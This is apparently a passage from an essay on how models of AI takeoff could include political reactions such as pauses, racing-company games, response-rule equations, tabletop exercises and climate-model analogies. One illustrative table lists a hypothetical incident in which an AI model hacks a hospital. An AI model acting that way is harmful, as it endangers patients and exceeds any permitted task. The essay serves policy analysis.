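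Estimates of political behavior can also go out of date. Leading the Future, a political fund created with more than $100 million to support pro-AI candidates, lost the only competitive race it entered in the 2026 general election. Companies are already changing their approach, according to International Business Times. OpenAI plans a public relations campaign that includes renaming data centers "AI compute campuses", and Meta is reportedly building a team to improve its relations with Democrats. If these efforts succeed, an equation based on how polls related to laws in 2026 would predict too many restrictions in 2028.

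The Lucas critique matters less for physical quantities, such as the number of operations a chip can perform per second, which is the same whether or not a treaty exists. For behavior, economists often respond to the critique by modeling people's goals and calculating what they would do under each policy. GATE does this for investment, but its planner cares only about average consumption, so no policy or level of capability could produce a backlash in the model.

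### Evaluating a policy and predicting events

The modeler may not need to know where a policy comes from. An imposed shock can be used to estimate what a pause would do, even if it can't be used to predict what will happen.

Suppose governments pause AI only in runs that would otherwise reach the milestone in 2029. The paused runs all reach it in 2031 instead. The other runs reach it in either 2031 or 2034, with an average of 2032.3. Someone who compared the two groups would conclude that a pause brings the milestone forward by 1.3 years, although every pause delayed it by two. If governments instead paused only the slowest runs, the same comparison would give a delay of 5.9 years.

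These comparisons fail because the speed of progress affects both the decision to pause and the date of the milestone. When the modeler imposes the pause and compares each run with its twin, the pause no longer depends on the speed of progress, and the comparison gives the correct answer of two years. Medical researchers assign treatments at random for the same reason. If doctors gave a drug only to their sickest patients, a simple comparison could make a useful drug look harmful.

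The defense works best if the policy has the same effect in every run. The effect of a waiting period varies, because it slows fast progress much more than slow progress. If governments adopt one only when progress is fast, an average over all runs would understate its effect. The modeler should report the effect separately for fast and slow runs, or average only over the runs where a government would probably act.

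### When a policy changes its own enforcement

The defense also assumes that the policy stays as the modeler specified it. Suppose a legislature passes a five-year pause that it must renew every year, with an 80% chance of success each time. The pause then has a 41% chance of lasting all five years, and lasts 3.4 years on average. A simulation of a five-year pause still shows the effect of five years without development, but it overstates the effect of passing the law. The error grows if a quiet first year makes later renewals less likely.

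Better algorithms can weaken enforcement in a similar way. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. In general,

$$\text{time to catch up} = h\,\log_2 c$$

where $h$ is the halving time and $c$ is the leader's compute advantage. The estimate for $h$ has a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months, which gives 17 to 47 months for a tenfold advantage.

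The pause itself would probably lengthen the halving time $h$ because, as Carlsmith notes, algorithms would probably improve more slowly if fewer people worked on them and had less compute for experiments. If $h$ doubled to 16 months, the secret project would need almost four and a half years, though automated researchers could shorten that time again. A stricter pause might therefore remain enforceable for longer, but a simulation with a fixed pause duration can't show this effect.

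Enforcement may also depend on when the pause starts. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines developments that could leave governments less able to restrain AI later. A pause that starts in 2030 might therefore be weaker than one that starts in 2027, but simulations usually give both the same strictness.

These problems are small for a policy such as Anthropic's voluntary 14-day waiting period, because a delay of about five weeks to ASI is unlikely to transform public opinion or China's strategy. A ten-year treaty is much harder to evaluate this way, because it would have to survive several elections, better algorithms and other countries' responses. Carlsmith thinks that a large group of countries could enforce limits on compute for at least a few years, but that algorithmic progress might prevent a pause from lasting decades.

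He suggests limits that become stricter over time. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, the limit would have to fall to an eighth of its original level after two years to keep that capability out of reach. A modeler can enter this falling limit directly, run the policy with several durations and levels of compliance, and leave the probability of each to a separate political forecast.

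## Models in which governments, companies and the public respond

Modelers can let policy respond to AI progress in three ways. They can write an equation for the political reaction, calculate what companies and governments with given goals would choose, or ask people to play those roles. Climate researchers have worked on the same problem for longer, and their models are a rough guide to how much data this work requires.

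### A response rule

A response rule is an equation that makes policy depend on capability, incidents or public opinion. A simple one gives the chance $p_t$ that a government restricts AI in month $t$:

$$p_t = 1-e^{-h_t}, \qquad h_t = 0.01 \times 4^{F_t} \times 3^{I_t} \times 2^{-L_t/6}$$

Capability $F$ runs from 0 at AC to 1 at the end of takeoff. $I$ measures recent incidents. It rises by 1 with each incident and halves every month. $L$ is the rival country's lead in months, which is negative while the rival is behind. With these numbers, which are invented, the chance roughly quadruples over the whole takeoff, triples after an incident and halves for every six months that the rival gains.

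| Month | Event | $F$ | $I$ | $L$ | Chance of a restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.1 | 0 | −6 | 2.3% |
| 2 | An AI model hacks a hospital | 0.2 | 1 | −6 | 7.6% |
| 3 | None | 0.3 | 0.5 | −6 | 5.1% |
| 4 | The rival steals a model and draws level | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 5 | A second incident | 0.5 | 1.125 | 0 | 6.7% |

The chance of a restriction during the five months is 22%. It would be 29% if the rival had stayed six months behind.

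In a simulation, a random draw each month decides whether a restriction begins. The restriction lowers research compute, which slows the growth of $F$ and changes the chance of a restriction in later months. The modeler also needs an equation for how often AI of a given capability causes incidents, and another for when the government lifts the restriction.

Under this rule, governments react to more capable AI, but a fast takeoff has a smaller total chance of a restriction because there are fewer months when one could begin. The next table assumes steady progress, no incidents and a rival six months behind.

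| Effect of a whole takeoff on the monthly chance | 18-month takeoff | 6-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 41% | 16% |
| Quadruples | 54% | 23% |
| Rises 16-fold | 86% | 48% |

A modeler who thinks that speed itself frightens governments would have to make the monthly chance depend on how fast $F$ rises. Doubling the pace halves the number of months, so the monthly chance would have to more than double for the overall chance to rise.

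*Stability of AI Governance Systems* (2026) models the public's reaction in more detail. People adjust their trust in institutions according to the views of others, their own predisposition and the controversies they see. The level of trust affects how often new controversies arise, so one controversy can lead to more. The model covers controversies over government use of AI, such as unfair allocation of resources, rather than takeoff, but a modeler could use a similar equation for $I$.

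*GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, uses AI instead of an equation to simulate political responses. In a pilot, simulated stakeholders rate a measure from −2 to +2 and report how important AI is to them. A simulated government weights the stakeholders by electoral power and estimates how likely the measure is to be adopted, including in a setting that follows an attack on a power grid. The model gave the intended answer in all eight fictional test cases. This is evidence that it can reason from incentives, but not that real governments follow the incentives its designers specified.

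### Companies that choose their own speed

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan models three identical AI companies that choose how fast to advance AI. Each picks a fixed share of its compute for capabilities research, uses 5% for safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. The equations for takeoff and danger are the same as in his pause simulations.

Every company is worth something if it survives takeoff, and one of them also wins a commercial prize. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning, from one-third to 55% if it is a year ahead of two equal rivals. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. A company that speeds up therefore gets the whole benefit of its better odds but ignores the losses it might cause the others.

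Gan measures the value of a month of delay by how much cumulative hazard it removes. Racing companies settle at the speed where this value equals

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Here $N$ is the number of companies, $r$ is the discount rate (0.25% a month), $\kappa$ is how much a month's head start improves the odds, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. With $N=3$, $\kappa = 0.075$ and $\pi = 0.5$, the threshold is about 8.3% a month, of which the prize accounts for 7.5%. Under a common rule that serves the companies' joint interest, the threshold is only $r$, because nobody gets ahead and the rule is set with everyone's losses counted.

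| Situation | Compute for capabilities research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Arriving early doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

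The first row is an input, because Gan chose $\kappa$ to make three racing companies spend 50% on research. The game therefore explains why companies might race at that speed but doesn't predict that they will. The results also depend on the size of the prize, $\pi$, which nobody has measured. If $\pi$ were 0.25 and $\kappa$ stayed the same, the companies would spend only 8% on research. If $\pi$ were 0.75, they would spend 95%, the most the game allows.

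The common rule in the table is a speed limit imposed from outside, since nobody in the game passes or enforces it. The game's results differ from those of a simulation with a fixed research share when a policy leaves companies free to choose their speed. For example, if safety research becomes 25% more productive, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63% in the simulation. In the game, the companies respond to the lower danger by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, so the probability falls only to 66%.

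Voluntary restraint has a similar weakness. If one company cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve. Gan also applies the game to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in the game it doesn't slow the race.

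Publishing research findings slows research. If every company shared its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and the companies would choose the same pace as under the common rule. But real companies would publish late or keep some findings secret, and foreign rivals would also benefit from the findings they did publish.

### Governments and the public as players

In Gan's pause game between two national governments, racing remains a stable outcome even when monitoring makes a joint pause possible. Each government's threat to resume racing if it catches the other cheating is believable because racing is worth 1.0 to it, while waiting as the other advances is worth only 0.6. Gan acknowledges that the values he assigns to national survival and strategic control are not based on evidence.

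The effect of a frightening accident differs between models of AI races. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that a warning shot, a disaster too small to end the race by itself, would change little. Each developer compares leading with following, and a catastrophe would harm it equally in either position, so the harm doesn't affect the comparison. The accident could even speed up the race if each developer thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's.

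In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies instead choose how fast to approach a rising safety threshold. According to Gan's summary, the companies can race forever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. An accident that convinced both companies that the risk was high could therefore end the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

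In the first of these models, an accident matters if it leads regulators to change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for harm. A modeler could use a response rule for the regulators' reaction and let the companies choose their speed under the new law.

Companies may also respond to regulation in ways lawmakers didn't intend. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models developers of general-purpose AI and the specialists who adapt their products, with regulation setting a minimum level of safety for each. As the title suggests, a weak minimum can backfire. This could happen if a developer does less safety work because the law requires the specialist to make up the difference.

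Some games include the press. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) has four players: a regulator, a developer, a user and a "commentariat" that can investigate the developer's claims. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) examines a similar role for the media. These games need a payoff for every player in every combination of choices. In one case in the four-player game, the regulator's payoff rises from −1 to 4 if it alone changes its choice. Such numbers largely determine what a rational regulator does, and polls or laws don't reveal them.

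### People in the roles

In a tabletop exercise, people choose the political reactions. Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, divides players into teams that represent governments and AI companies. Over several rounds, the teams choose policies and research investments, negotiate, and respond to each other's moves, while facilitators decide the results. A player acting as president might nationalize a company or propose a treaty because of an argument another player just made, a reaction that a modeler would be unlikely to write into an equation.

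In 2024, the facilitators of Intelligence Rising published lessons from 43 games. Teams repeatedly reached international agreements and then struggled to maintain them. Cybersecurity was often critical, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. These observations don't measure how likely each outcome is. *AI 2027* doesn't report how often players slowed AI down in the roughly 25 exercises that informed it.

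Even a full count would not give a real-world probability. If players slowed AI down in 10 of 25 games, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 23% to 59%, and that range accounts only for chance. The players aren't a random sample of future presidents and ministers, and they don't face voters or lose money. Facilitators also give many groups the same background and similar crises, so a mistake in the scenario affects all of their games.

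Organizers could learn more by varying one thing at a time. For example, they could randomly assign half of the groups to a version with an AI accident and half to a version without one. The difference between the two halves would show how the accident affected these players, which is easier to interpret than the share who chose a pause.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a much simpler race game to compare people with language models. Two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Unsafe development moves a company forward 1.5 steps instead of one but raises the chance that the company loses everything at the end. The race lasts nine rounds on average. The study finds that people vary more than the models, which tend toward extreme strategies. Replacing human players with AI would allow thousands of games to be run, but could also remove the disagreements that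 make politics hard to predict.

### How climate researchers add politics

Climate researchers often keep policy outside their models but standardize their assumptions about it. Their reference scenarios describe population, the economy and technology without climate policy, and researchers then combine each scenario with a level of warming pressure from greenhouse gases. In *A new scenario framework for climate change research*, Kriegler, Edmonds and colleagues (2014) proposed adding shared policy assumptions, including goals and instruments, as a third dimension. Research groups that use the same assumptions can compare their results.

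Each group of takeoff modelers currently chooses its own policy to simulate, so a difference between two published delays may come from the policy, the model or both. The groups could now agree to simulate a shared set of policies, such as a worldwide halving of compute growth that starts in January 2028, lasts five years and is announced one year in advance. This would not show which policy governments are likely to adopt, however.

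Moore, Lacasse and colleagues (2022), in *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system*, made policy an output of their model. They divide the public into supporters of climate policy, opponents and neutral people. Public opinion changes policy, which the model represents as a carbon price. The carbon price affects emissions, which affect temperature, and people's experience of the weather changes their opinion. A parameter called status quo bias sets how large a majority is needed to change policy and how slowly policy then changes.

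Moore and colleagues chose eight feedbacks after a four-day workshop and a literature search. Several of these feedbacks may have counterparts in AI.

| Feedback in the climate model | Possible counterpart in AI |
|---|---|
| People adopt opinions that are common in their social group | The same process, applied to opinions about AI |
| Unusual weather affects belief in climate change | Accidents and job losses affect fear of AI |
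| A policy creates groups that defend it, or provokes opponents | Safety auditors defend a rule, or AI companies fund its opponents |
| A new law signals what society approves of | A pause makes AI seem more dangerous |
| Wider use makes clean technology cheaper | Better algorithms make dangerous AI cheaper |

The last counterpart works in the opposite direction, because cheaper AI makes a restriction harder to enforce, while cheaper clean energy makes a climate target easier to meet.

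Moore and colleagues estimated nine parameters for opinion, perception and policy from surveys and carbon prices in nine rich countries between 2013 and 2020. They ran the model 20,000 times and gave more weight to parameter values that reproduced these data well. They used Sweden's experience with carbon pricing from 1991 to 2005 to help estimate two more parameters. They drew another 11 mostly from uniform distributions, then simulated the rest of the century 100,000 times and sorted the runs into five groups.

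| Group | Share of runs | Warming by the 2090s | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal path | 48% | 2.3°C | Emissions peak in the early 2030s |
| Aggressive action | 28% | 1.8°C | Support spreads quickly and technology works well |
| Technical challenges | 18% | 3.0°C | Similar policy, but technology stays expensive |
| Delayed recognition | 4% | 3.1°C | People get used to warming and politics reacts slowly |
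| Little and late | 2% | 3.6°C | The public is divided and policy waits until after 2080 |

In 98% of runs, warming is at least half a degree below the 3.9°C the model gives without climate policy. If the model is roughly right, a simulation that left policy out would almost always predict too much warming. The shares are less reliable than they look in the table, because they depend on the ranges the researchers chose for parameters they couldn't estimate.

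Modelers have continued to work on such feedbacks. *Climate-denying rumor propagation in a coupled socio-climate model*, for example, studies how misinformation affects global temperature.

The structure of Moore's model would be easier to transfer to AI than its parameters, but the model advances one year at a time, and an AI takeoff could be over within two years. In the model, policy in the rest of the world also follows policy in rich countries after a delay, so it doesn't represent two countries racing to build a dangerous technology. In *How to model society's response to climate change* (2022), Moore lists strategic interactions between countries as future work.

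### Parameters that nobody can estimate yet

Governments have made climate policy for decades, but Moore writes that the long-term data needed to calibrate such a model, covering opinion, policy and behavior in many countries, doesn't exist. The eight years of surveys and prices helped narrow down how opinion changes, but were less useful for estimating how political institutions respond. The parameters for institutional response are the ones a takeoff modeler would most like to reuse. They also strongly affect the outcome, because, as Moore told UC Davis, small changes in political responsiveness can set off a chain of feedbacks.

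There is much less data for AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) has survey results from only two years, 2022 and 2023, so it gives a single change over time. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has 14,239 observations on the public's preferences for regulation, but it compares different people. Those who see a high risk may differ from the rest in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much one person's support would rise after an accident. In the study's regressions, the coefficient is positive for people who see a high risk and negative for people who are neutral about the risk, so the relationship between perceived risk and support isn't linear.

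*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) examines how politicians in 33 parliaments respond to AI's effect on work, and distinguishes between regulation, retraining and public investment in AI. A frightened legislature may therefore choose a policy that doesn't slow AI, or one that speeds it up, but the simple response rule allows only restrictions.

A modeler can learn little from a short record about how incidents affect restrictions. Suppose that over two years, restrictions began in two of the four months with a serious incident and in one of the 20 months without. Incidents would appear to make a restriction ten times as likely, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.2 to 86 times. If AI also became more capable throughout the two years, the modeler would struggle to separate the effect of incidents from that of capability.

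Leaving a reaction out of a model amounts to assuming that it has no effect. In the climate model, even a very small effect of weather on opinion could lead to substantially different results from no effect. But a response rule with guessed parameters can produce almost any forecast. In the simple rule, changing one parameter moved the chance of a restriction during an 18-month takeoff from 41% to 86%. That range is too wide for a forecast of when ASI will arrive. The comparison between takeoffs is more useful, because the shorter takeoff had the smaller chance of a restriction with every value in the table.

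Modelers can also test whether a response rule predicts anything. Moore and colleagues re-estimated their model's parameters with one year of data left out at a time, to check how well the model did without that year. The record for AI is too short for much of this, but a modeler could publish a response rule and its parameters at the start of 2027, then compare its monthly probabilities with the restrictions governments introduce that year.
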